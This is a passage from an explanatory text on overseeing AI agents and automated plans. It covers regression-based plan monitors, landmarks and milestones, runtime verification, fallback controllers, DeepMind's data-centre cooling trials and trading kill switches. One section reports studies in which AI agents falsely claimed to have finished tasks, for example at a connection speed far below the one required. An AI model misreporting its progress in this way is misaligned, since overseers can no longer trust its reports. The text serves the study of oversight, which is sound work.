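### Flexible order and derived facts

If the order of some steps doesn't matter, conditions derived from one fixed order can cause false alarms. Suppose the driver has to put the cake, the flowers and the candles on the hotel's table, and the plan lists them in that order. The driver has left the candles at the bakery, but the hotel staff have already put out their own. Every condition in the plan requires either that the candles are in the van or that all three things are on the table. Neither is true, so the monitor calls for a new plan, even though the driver only needs to carry in the cake and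 the flowers.

*Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) treats a plan as viable as long as at least one permissible order of its steps still works. Fifteen independent steps can be done in about 1.3 trillion orders, but these orders share so many conditions that there are only 32,767 distinct conditions to check. With more than about fifteen such steps, even the list of distinct conditions becomes unwieldy.

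On standard test problems, the flexible monitor could continue from up to 2.5 times as many states as the fixed-order monitor, though this count includes states that could never occur. The difference was larger in problems that Muise and colleagues built to show it. In one set, a randomly chosen fact became false at every step. As the plans got longer, the fixed-order monitor's chance of reaching the goal fell towards zero, while the flexible monitor always reached it.

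Regression is harder when a plan depends on facts that no action changes directly. Whether the hotel is reachable, for example, is derived from which roads are open. A great many routes would do, and an exact condition would have to list them all. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, instead use one set of basic facts that is enough to establish the derived fact, such as the roads on a single route. Their most thorough method starts with all the facts that bear on the derived fact and removes each one in turn if the rest are still enough.

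This preserves half of Fritz and McIlraith's guarantee. The monitor still never approves a plan that cannot work, but it may raise an alarm when a road on its list closes and another would have worked. Little and Muise tested this by changing one fact at a random point in a plan, 10,000 times for each problem and setting. In a power-network domain, the plan could continue without replanning 72% of the time on the smallest problem and 19% on the largest. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it could continue about once in 400 attempts. One of the Sokoban problems had only three basic facts and 70 derived ones, so the monitor could ignore little.

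### Errors in the model and the goal

All these methods need a plan that a computer can read. Planning researchers usually write theirs in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and language models can now write plans in it too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models 360 new planning tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. One plan, from OpenAI's GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. A program could derive the conditions for every step, though few people would learn much from reading the plan.

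An agent told to win back an unhappy client does not produce plans of this kind, because nobody can say exactly what a step such as "apologise tactfully" requires or makes true. Office work with fixed rules is more promising. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents used a formal language to write their plans for jobs such as cancelling an airline booking. A verifier checked each plan against the company's rules before the agent could use any tool, and a monitor blocked individual actions that would have broken a rule. In 207 tasks, no agent broke any of the formalised rules.

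The *Soteria* monitor also checks the result of every action. If a result contradicts the description of the tool that produced it, the monitor aborts the run, because the domain model used for verification must be wrong. PLANEX would retry the step, which is sensible when a robot has lost its grip on a box but not when the model's description of pushing is wrong.

Language models cannot yet write domain models reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 96% of the PDDL they wrote on one benchmark was grammatically correct, but at most 34% had the right meaning. They did much better at the narrower task of translating video-game testers' requests into formal goals. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that all six models were right more than 92% of the time. *Automating Domain Model Generation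 and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives an example of an error that is easy to overlook, a domain model that contains both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same fact. If an action updates only one of them, a monitor could approve a step onto an occupied tile. In *Soteria*, people checked the machine-written rules clause by clause.

An error in the planner's map carries over into the conditions, just as it does into a simulation. If the map omits the bridge's weight limit, the lists of conditions will too. To guard against this, the manager can have the computer derive the conditions again from the bakery's own, rougher model. If "van under three tonnes" appears on only one of the lists, the manager has reason to investigate before the van leaves.

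A perfect model does not help if the goal is wrong. *Goal Alignment* (2023) sets out the standard definition, under which a plan succeeds if it reaches a state that contains the specified goal facts, whatever else is true in that state. If the goal is "parcel scanned as delivered", the conditions will include a driver at the loading bay but nothing about the sun.

The manager could add "cake in the hotel kitchen" to the goal. No step in the loading-bay plan puts the cake there, so regression would leave this condition on every list, including the one for the first step. The plan would require the cake to be in the hotel kitchen before anyone had loaded it into the van, and the monitor would reject the plan at the start. But regression only covers requirements that someone has thought to write down.

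## Choosing milestones that any successful plan must pass

Many AI agents don't supply a plan that a computer could use for regression, and some decide each step only when they come to it. The overseer can still choose milestones and check whether the agent reaches them. But badly chosen milestones will lead the overseer to either stop good plans or let bad ones continue.

### Habits and the planner's own list

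Milestones are easiest to draw from experience, but a good plan can miss them. If vans bound for the hotel are usually on the main bridge by three o'clock, the manager could make that a milestone. The van that goes north to the depot would miss it, even if its plan was good. Monitoring software can have the same weakness. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes earlier work that detects abandoned plans using a library of known ways to reach each goal. An agent using a way that isn't in the library could look as if it had given up.

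The scheduling program could instead write its own list. Its milestones would fit the plan, depot included, but they might be vague ("delivery on track") or easy ("van has left the bakery"). Suppose 80% of the program's plans succeed, and 95% of the successful ones pass a certain milestone. If 90% of the failing plans also pass it, seeing a plan pass raises its chance of success only from 80% to 81%. If only 20% of the failing plans pass it, the chance rises to 95%. So the manager should ask how a failing plan would miss each milestone. This matters even more if training has rewarded the program for passing checks.

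### Facts that no plan can avoid

Landmarks follow from the goal and the domain model, so they depend neither on the overseer's habits nor on the planner's choices. The overseer does not even need to see the plan. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define them for a task with a set of possible actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A fact L is a landmark if, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from I to G,

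L is true after a₁, …, aᵢ for some i from 0 to n.

"Every sequence" includes plans that nobody has thought of yet. The cake starts on one bank of the river and the hotel is on the other, so "cake on the hotel's bank" is a landmark whether the cake travels by the usual route, the depot route or a ferry. "Cake on the main bridge" is a landmark only if there is no other way across.

Every successful plan passes every landmark, so the 95% in the example above becomes 100%. If the model is right and a landmark can no longer come true, the plan has failed. A landmark can still be too easy to be informative. "Cake in a vehicle" may well be a landmark, but most failing deliveries would pass it too.

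*Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) explains how a program can find landmarks by working back from the goal. If every action that achieves a landmark requires the same fact, that fact is a candidate. To test it, the program deletes all the actions that make the fact true and checks whether the goal is still reachable. To save time, the check ignores that actions can also make facts false. This can only make the goal easier to reach, so if the goal is still unreachable, the candidate is a landmark.

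This test misses some landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. Most programs therefore find only some landmarks, as *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) notes. An overseer can accept this because missing a landmark leaves one fewer milestone to check but does not cause a false alarm.

Some landmark orders are necessary, because one fact has to be true before another can become true. Hoffmann and colleagues also define "reasonable" orders, which only save effort. If you want a tower of toy blocks with A on B and B on C, it is reasonable to put B on C first, since otherwise you have to take A off again. A plan that puts A on B first wastes a few moves but can still succeed, so breaking a reasonable order should not count as failure.

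### Following a box to the airport

Pereira and colleagues illustrate landmarks with a delivery between two cities. One city has locations L1, L2 and L3 and an airport, A1. The other has only an airport, A2. A box at L2 has to get to A2. The truck starts at L3 and the plane at A2. Every successful plan passes these landmarks in this order:

1. The truck is at L2, and so is the box.
2. The box is in the truck, and the truck is at A1.
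3. The box and the plane are both at A1.
4. The box is in the plane, and the plane is at A2.
5. The box is at A2.

The full list also contains the starting positions and a landmark with alternatives, namely that the truck must be at L1, L3 or A1 before it can drive to L2. The list doesn't specify when the plane flies to A1, so it would not count as a deviation if the plane went before the truck moved or after the box arrived.

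The shortest plan takes eight actions. In a worse plan with twelve actions, the truck loads the box, unloads it at L2, drives to L1 and comes back for it. This plan passes all five landmarks in order, so a monitor that only checked off landmarks would not detect the detour.

To catch detours, Pereira and colleagues use the landmarks to predict the next action. Their program predicts actions that either require a landmark that is true now or achieve a landmark that is one action away. At the start, it predicts that the truck will drive to L2 or the plane will fly to A1, and any other action is suspect. A separate test estimates how many steps remain to the goal and flags any action that increases the estimate.

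The researchers tested this in eight standard planning domains, with 15 to 30 problems in each, after marking the wasted actions by hand. The program could see every action. In the table, precision is the share of flagged actions that were wasted, and recall is the share of wasted actions that the program flagged. The combined results use Fast-Forward, a well-known distance estimate.

| Domain | Landmarks alone: precision | Landmarks alone: recall | With distance: precision | With distance: recall |
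|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-Log | 19% | 73% | 100% | 94% |
| Depots | 31% | 65% | 81% | 100% |
| Easy-IPC-Grid | 35% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 41% | 97% | 88% | 79% |
| Logistics | 26% | 87% | 100% | 91% |
| Satellite | 13% | 70% | 88% | 47% |
| Sokoban | 1% | 21% | 80% | 57% |
| Zeno-Travel | 33% | 77% | 100% | 93% |

On its own, the landmark test found most of the wasted steps in every domain except Sokoban, but more than half of its alarms were false in every domain. Adding the distance estimate removed most of the false alarms. The landmarks helped the combination more in some domains than in others. The distance estimate did just as well without them in Logistics, but in Driver-Log more than half of the distance estimate's alarms were false until the landmarks were added.

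Some of these figures do not fit the published procedure, which flags an action only if both tests flag it. That procedure cannot catch more wasted steps than the landmark test alone, yet recall in Depots rose from 65% with the landmark test to 100% with both. The program that produced the results may have combined the tests differently.

In Satellite, where satellites have to take pictures and send them to the ground, the combination missed more than half of the wasted steps. Pereira and colleagues found that the distance estimates usually failed to detect these steps. Sokoban was also difficult. Fast-Forward ignores the facts that an action makes false, so it is a poor guide to a puzzle that one push into a corner can make unsolvable.

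The distance test has a more basic problem when the plan is opaque. A crude estimate of the distance to the goal rises for both a wasted step and a clever detour, as it does when the van drives north. People in the experiments could tell which steps were wasted because they could follow the plans. A rising estimate therefore justifies a closer look, but it is much weaker evidence of failure than a landmark that can no longer come true.

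### When the model lacks an action

The landmarks of a model are the facts that all its successful plans have in common:

landmarks = F(π₁) ∩ F(π₂) ∩ F(π₃) ∩ …

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the successful plans, and F(π) is the set of facts that are true at some point during plan π. Adding an action to the model can create new successful plans, but the old ones still succeed, so the set of landmarks stays the same or shrinks. A model that lacks an action may therefore have false landmarks.

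Suppose the manager's model contains bridges but no boats. When the landmark program deletes the bridge crossings, the cake can't reach the hotel in the model, so the program lists "cake on a bridge" as a landmark. The planner then hires a boat. The cake arrives early, but the monitor has raised a false alarm because the plan skipped a supposedly unavoidable milestone. People use AI planners partly to find options like the boat, so these false alarms will tend to occur on the plans they were hoping for.

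Pereira and Meneguzzi study an observer with an incomplete model who watches an agent with a complete one. The observer may not know, for example, whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. They look for landmarks in an optimistic version of the observer's model, in which actions have all the effects they might have, except that they never make a fact false, and uncertain requirements are dropped. Any plan that could work for the agent also works in this version, so if every plan that works in it requires a certain fact, the agent will need that fact too. The manager could do something similar by adding every crossing that might exist, including boats and helicopters. That would remove "cake on a bridge" from the list but keep "cake on the hotel's bank". This helps only with actions that somebody has thought of.

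If a plan skips a milestone, either the plan has failed or the model is wrong. Later milestones can help settle which. For example, if the cake is in the hotel kitchen but never crossed a bridge, either the model was wrong or the cake is not the one from the bakery.

### An engine that stayed on

On 17 May 1999, NASA let a set of AI programs called Remote Agent control its spacecraft Deep Space 1. The ground staff gave Remote Agent goals, and it made and carried out its own plans. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that Remote Agent soon alarmed the staff, because its search for a first plan took a different course from the one they had seen on the ground. The cause was harmless. The spacecraft had a different file of asteroids to photograph, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem.

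At about seven the next morning, the staff realised that Remote Agent had not given the expected command to stop the ion engine. Plan execution seemed to be blocked, but spacecraft data showed that Remote Agent was otherwise working properly and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the staff sent commands to learn more about the program's state before doing anything that might change it. They stopped the experiment late that afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, then turned the engine off.

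Two parts of the program that carried out the plan were each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the code two years earlier, as described in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. In that case, one part checked for new events and went to sleep if there were none. If an event occurred between the check and the sleep, that part missed the signal and stayed asleep. This kind of fault appears only with very unlucky timing, and the one on Deep Space 1 had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system tests. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) puts the number of earlier runs on Earth at about 3,000.

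People did not need to understand the fault to notice that the engine was still running. Health readings would not have been enough, because a program that waits forever can still produce normal readings. The unfamiliar search, by contrast, worried people only because it differed from what they were used to.

The end of thrusting was also nearly a landmark. The mission called for only about 12 hours of thrust, to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid in July, so any acceptable plan had to stop the engine after about that long. But this was an easy case for the overseers because they had designed and rehearsed the scenario.

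### Progress reports from AI agents

An overseer with no tools for measuring progress might ask an AI agent how far it has got. Reporting progress should be easier for the agent than predicting whether it will succeed, since the answer already exists in the environment. Much software relies on such reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 let signals from the model determine when the work ends.

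The researchers tested the reports on a benchmark in which an agent solves a simulated customer's phone and internet problems. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a label for one of four stages: needing information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Before looking at the agent's label, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the correct label from its state. They could not tell from the environment whether an agent still needed information, so they accepted either "needing information" or "ready to act" until something in the environment had changed.

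Of the eleven models that took the full test, four usually left the label out. Four generations of OpenAI models that did report gave these percentages of correct labels:

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra put some extra formatting around their messages, which was ignored in calculating their figures. A program that required the exact format would have rejected all of GPT-6 Astra's labels.

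When the older models were wrong during the work, they usually named a stage they had already left. The newest models tested were much better during the work but often failed to report that they had finished. Claude Opus 5 was right 95% of the time during the work and 64% after completion, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74% and 64% of the time. Some of the errors after completion may come from a different interpretation of "completed". GPT-6 Astra used that label only after the customer had written something like "fixed" or "thanks", and never after handing a customer over to a human.

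A late report of completion loses the overseer a little time, but a premature one can end the work with the problem unsolved. In one run, a model reported that it was done at a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked for reports at fixed points in 12 scripted tasks. The agents often left the report out or went on with the task instead. Telling them the correct stage generally did not eliminate these failures, so not knowing the stage cannot fully explain them. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the state of the task had not changed. Because they made both changes together, this comparison does not show which one caused the increase. Either way, an overseer should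 be suspicious when an agent that has just lost access to something reports that it has finished.

### Setting dates and spacing checks

Wang and colleagues could detect the errors because they were able to compare the reports with the state of the environment. Overseers should also check milestones in the environment itself. The bakery manager should ask the hotel kitchen whether the cake has arrived, and someone whose agent was meant to cancel a booking should look in the booking system. An agent's report is still useful for deciding when to check.

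A landmark doesn't specify when it must be reached, so the overseer has to add a deadline. Suppose the drive from the river to the hotel takes at least ten minutes. If the cake is not on the hotel's side of the river by ten to four, no plan can deliver it by four o'clock, but by then it is too late to do anything else. If a taxi can bring a spare cake from the bakery in thirty minutes, the manager has to decide whether to send for it by half past three, so that should be the milestone's deadline. A van that is still on the wrong side of the river then may arrive on time, but if the manager waits for it, the spare cake can no longer arrive by four.

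The spacing of checks depends on how much the overseer can afford to lose between them. Suppose a failing plan loses c pounds an hour, stopping it takes r hours, and the overseer can bear a loss of M pounds. In the worst case the plan goes wrong just after a check, so the gap g between checks should satisfy

c × (g + r) ≤ M.

If a bad oven schedule ruins £40 of pastries an hour, going back to the old schedule takes half an hour, and the bakery can bear a loss of £100, the checks can be up to two hours apart. They have to be closer together if a check may miss the fault. Losses often come unevenly, so the overseer should also check just before any step that is expensive to reverse.

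Landmarks may not fall where the overseer needs them. In the airport example, there are none between the plane's take-off with the box and its landing, however long the flight. The planner's own list can fill such gaps if each entry has a time and somebody can check it. An entry could give the plane's position an hour after take-off, for example.

Well-spaced milestones also reduce the strain on the people monitoring a plan. In a rehearsal for Remote Agent, the operations team monitored key events and took breaks between them, which Nayak and colleagues found effective and not overtaxing. During the flight, however, the Remote Agent team monitored around the clock.

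The overseer should fix the dates and tolerances before the plan starts. Once the plan is running, anyone can explain away a missed milestone by saying the delay is part of the plan, and nobody can prove them wrong. Pereira and colleagues have the observer choose in advance what share of an agent's actions may be wasted before the agent counts as having abandoned its goal. With a tolerance of 30%, two wasted actions out of nine are acceptable and three are not. They admit that the threshold is subjective and compare it to patience. It is easier to choose a sensible threshold before the plan starts than when it is already running late.

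## Setting limits that hold whatever the plan is

To choose milestones, an overseer needs some idea of how far a plan should have got by a certain time. The overseer needs to know less about the plan to set an invariant, because an invariant must hold at every moment of any plan. To check that the wedding cake stays below 8°C, the manager needs only a thermometer in the van, and the same thermometer will work if the planner switches to a ferry. But a plan can respect every limit and achieve nothing, since the cake would also stay cold in a refrigerated van that never left the bakery.

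### What a finite record can show

In computer science, a *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as a set of such runs.

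- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a step i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β is any endless continuation. Once the cake has reached 9°C, nothing that happens later can make it true that the cake was always below 8°C. But no finite record can refute the claim "The cake eventually reaches the hotel", because the van could still arrive however long it has been away.

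Many requirements both forbid one thing and demand another. "The cake stays below 8°C until it reaches the hotel" forbids a warm cake before delivery and also demands a delivery. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In principle, an overseer can therefore split any requirement into a safety part, whose violation will show in the record, and a liveness part, whose violation never will.

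An invariant is the simplest safety property, since the monitor only has to check the present state. For other safety properties, the monitor also has to remember some of what happened earlier. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file, which requires the monitor to remember whether the program has read one.

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies such monitors, uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided. As Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, explains, a monitor reports a violation only if every possible continuation would violate the requirement, and it reports success only if every continuation would satisfy it. Neither verdict can change later. For a bakery that never closes, the possible verdicts are these:

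| Requirement | Can the monitor report success? | Can it report a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The cold room is always below 8°C | No | Yes |
| The cake eventually reaches the hotel | Yes | No |
| The cake stays below 8°C until it reaches the hotel | Yes | Yes |
| Every order eventually leads to a delivery | No | No |
| Every order leads to a delivery within two hours | No | Yes |

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements like the fourth to show that some properties cannot be monitored at all. The monitor cannot conclusively report success after a delivery, because the next order might never arrive, or a violation while a customer is waiting, because the van might turn up ten minutes later.

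Adding "within two hours" solves half the problem, because the monitor can now report a violation as soon as an order is two hours old. Amara and colleagues proved more generally, for a standard logic of timed requirements, that a monitor can detect every violation as long as everything the requirement says must eventually happen has a time limit.

"Undecided" is not much help to someone who has to act now. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* describes a refinement that replaces it with "presumably true" and "presumably false".<br>

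Under the scheme in this 2018 work, the requirement that a cake stay cold is "presumably true" if the cake has stayed cold so far, and the requirement that it arrive is "presumably false" if it has not arrived yet. These verdicts can still change, so they justify attention rather than an alarm.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied which rules can be enforced by a monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor must reject a run at some definite step, based only on the run up to that point, so it also rules out every possible continuation. The rules it can enforce are therefore all safety properties. For example, it can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver them.

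A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by stopping the program. A maximum waiting time in seconds is one exception, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. If the cake is due at four o'clock and the manager stops the van then, the cake is still late. A deadline lets the overseer detect the failure, but to prevent it the overseer has to act earlier and do something other than stop the program.

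Other requirements cannot be checked from a single run. Schneider's example is a ban on information flowing from one variable to another. Whether information flows depends on what would have happened in runs where the first variable had a different value. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues had this problem, since no single summary could prove that its tone depended on the applicant's nationality.

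### Acting while there is still a way back

Suppose the bakery's van drives itself at 10 m/s towards a closed barrier. It can brake at 5 m/s², and it takes 0.5 seconds to start braking after the monitor's signal. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 m.

The monitor must therefore give the signal at least 15 metres before the barrier. If it signals at 10 metres, the van travels another 5 metres before the brakes come on and hits the barrier at about 7 m/s.

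A *recoverable state* is one from which a known fallback can still make the system safe. Here the fallback is braking, and the van's state is recoverable if the barrier is at least 15 metres away. At 20 m/s, the van would need 50 metres. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it would need 25 metres at the original speed. The monitor must trigger braking while the state is still recoverable. If it checks only every half-second, the van travels 5 metres between checks, so the monitor must brake whenever the distance is under 20 metres.

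None of these numbers depends on why the van is heading for the barrier, so the monitor needs a good model of the fallback but not of the plan. If the van starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor brakes whenever the next action might take the van out of the recoverable set, the van will never hit the barrier, whatever its route.

The limit on the cake's temperature needs a similar margin. If the cake warms by 0.1°C a minute after the cooling fails, and the nearest fridge is twenty minutes away, the alarm has to go off at 6°C.

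The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects the danger promptly. Bollig describes a system in which every error eventually produces a visible sign, but the delay can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed margin is enough. Some steps, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, have no fallback, so the overseer has to decide beforehand whether to allow them.

### A trusted controller in reserve

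Engineers often pair an advanced controller they do not fully trust with a simple one they do. The advanced controller normally runs the system, but a switch gives control to the simple one before the system can leave the states from which the simple one can keep it safe. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Aviation engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*.

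The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system of this kind to guard against pilot error. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, without any information about what the pilot was trying to do.

Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, and they can replace the advanced controller without repeating that work. A better fallback also gives the advanced controller more freedom. With brakes twice as strong, the van could safely come within 10 metres of the barrier at 10 m/s before the switch had to act.

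In reinforcement learning, a *shield* does a similar job one action at a time. It blocks actions that could lead to an unrecoverable state and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. This is particularly useful during training, when the agent learns by trying things out. The shield's model can be much simpler than the agent's task. For the van, it would have to include positions, speeds and barriers, but not cakes or customers.

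The monitor in *Soteria* did much the same for language-model agents, with a company's rules in place of the barriers.

### Cooling Google's data centres

The servers in a data centre give off heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. In 2016, DeepMind reported that neural networks recommending settings for this equipment had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. Separate networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep it within its operating limits.

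At that stage, people still vetted and carried out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, so DeepMind and Google let the system control the cooling directly.

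Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded the combinations in which it had low confidence, then chose the best remaining one that satisfied safety constraints written by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them.

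If the system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. The operators could also exit AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules would take over. This is close to the Simplex arrangement but adds a filter on each action.

The system found settings that surprised the operators. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, described how it learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The constraints could protect the servers while the system tried this, whether or not anyone expected it to work. But the system could have wasted electricity without violating the constraints, so the operators had to measure energy use to know whether it was saving any.

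Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of 12% when autonomous control began and around 30% nine months later, measured as energy per unit of cooling compared with the period before AI control. The 30% is therefore not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings reported for such systems may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

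Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability by keeping the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials and gives more detail about the limits. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, at two sites. One was a university cooling plant, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

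In each three-month trial, control of the plant alternated between the AI system and the existing rules, usually a day at a time. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the existing rules beforehand, so the savings might have been larger at an average plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not from a broad and lasting rollout.

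The system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. It could guarantee the constraints on actions by discarding any setting outside the permitted range. The others depended on the future, so it used ten neural networks to predict the result of each candidate action. For an upper limit u, it kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, about 7°C, and the average prediction is 44.5°F. The action passes if σ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.8. The system therefore kept further away from a limit when its predictions were less certain. This helps only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. All ten could make the same mistake.

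The system satisfied the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. The researchers had accepted that they could not guarantee the constraints would always be met, partly because of the weather.

The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for deciding when to turn chillers on or off. To protect the chillers, the plant could not turn them on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off at the wrong moment could leave the building short of cooling. The researchers used fixed rules based on expert knowledge and past data for this decision instead of the networks.

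The handover rules made it harder to give the AI system control than to take it away. The existing control rules ran the plant by default, and the AI system could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the existing rules automatically if the AI system broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also turn the AI system off if it was uncomfortable with the recommendations. After a manual shutdown, a person at Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI system could resume.

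### Limits that are missing or too tight

Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily see whether a situation violated a constraint, but found it very difficult to list all the constraints in advance. They had never needed to write them down so precisely. The bakery manager had the same trouble with the frozen cake, and set a limit for its temperature but none for its icing.

A monitor can also miss some ways of breaking a limit. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the monitor detects every operation that sends one, including obscure ones deep in the system.

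An optimiser also tends to push right up to a limit, so small measurement errors matter. In one of the buildings, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, so the AI system learned to set the chiller to 47°F. Luo and colleagues regard this as a useful correction for poor calibration. But if the main sensor had been reading too low, the water would have been warmer than the limit allowed without triggering an alarm. Deliberately falsified readings would be harder to deal with.

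Limits can also be too tight. Schneider notes that a stricter rule enforces the weaker one it implies, but may also forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids everything. In the building trials, conflicting constraints accidentally left the system with no permitted action.

The researchers found less obvious cases when they compared the AI system's decisions with those of the existing rules. Several times, the existing rules had taken an action that the AI system would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The researchers and Trane then relaxed those constraints. The comparison works only for actions that the old rules already take, so it cannot show when a limit is blocking something new. To find those cases, an overseer could record the forbidden actions that the planner rates most highly and ask an expert whether the limit is necessary in each case.

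Finally, harm can build up from actions that are each within their limits. The scheduling program, if limited to £200 per flour order, could still place fifty orders in a morning, so the manager also needs a limit on total spending. Limits on totals matter even more in financial markets, where in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a huge number of unintended orders within an hour.

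## Automatic stops in algorithmic trading

Financial markets have more experience than most fields with programs that act faster than people can follow. An algorithmic trading system decides whether to trade, when, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. Its overseers include the firm that runs it, the broker that connects it to the market and the exchange that matches its orders with other people's. Most of their automatic controls measure simple things, such as order size or the speed of a price change, so they work the same way whether or not anyone understands why the program is trading.

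### Who can stop a trade

| Protection | Who operates it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each order | The firm or its broker | Block orders that are too large, too frequent or too far from the market price |
| Position and loss limits | The firm or its broker | Block further orders once total exposure or losses reach a threshold |
| Real-time alerts | Traders and separate risk staff | Draw attention to unusual activity |
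| Kill switch | The firm or the exchange | Cancels orders that have not yet traded |
| Pauses and halts | The exchange | Stop trading in one security or in the whole market |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. These brokers must block orders that look like mistakes and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still listed the rule in 2026.

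The European equivalent, known as RTS 6, is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to the trader must monitor the algorithm. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU.

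RTS 6 also requires a kill switch. According to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders at once with a single decision. But a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. A firm that has bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake still owns them after using it, so RTS 6 also requires a plan for managing the remaining positions.

Exchanges need their own controls in case a firm's controls fail. A companion EU standard, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to be able to cancel a member's orders themselves.

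### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

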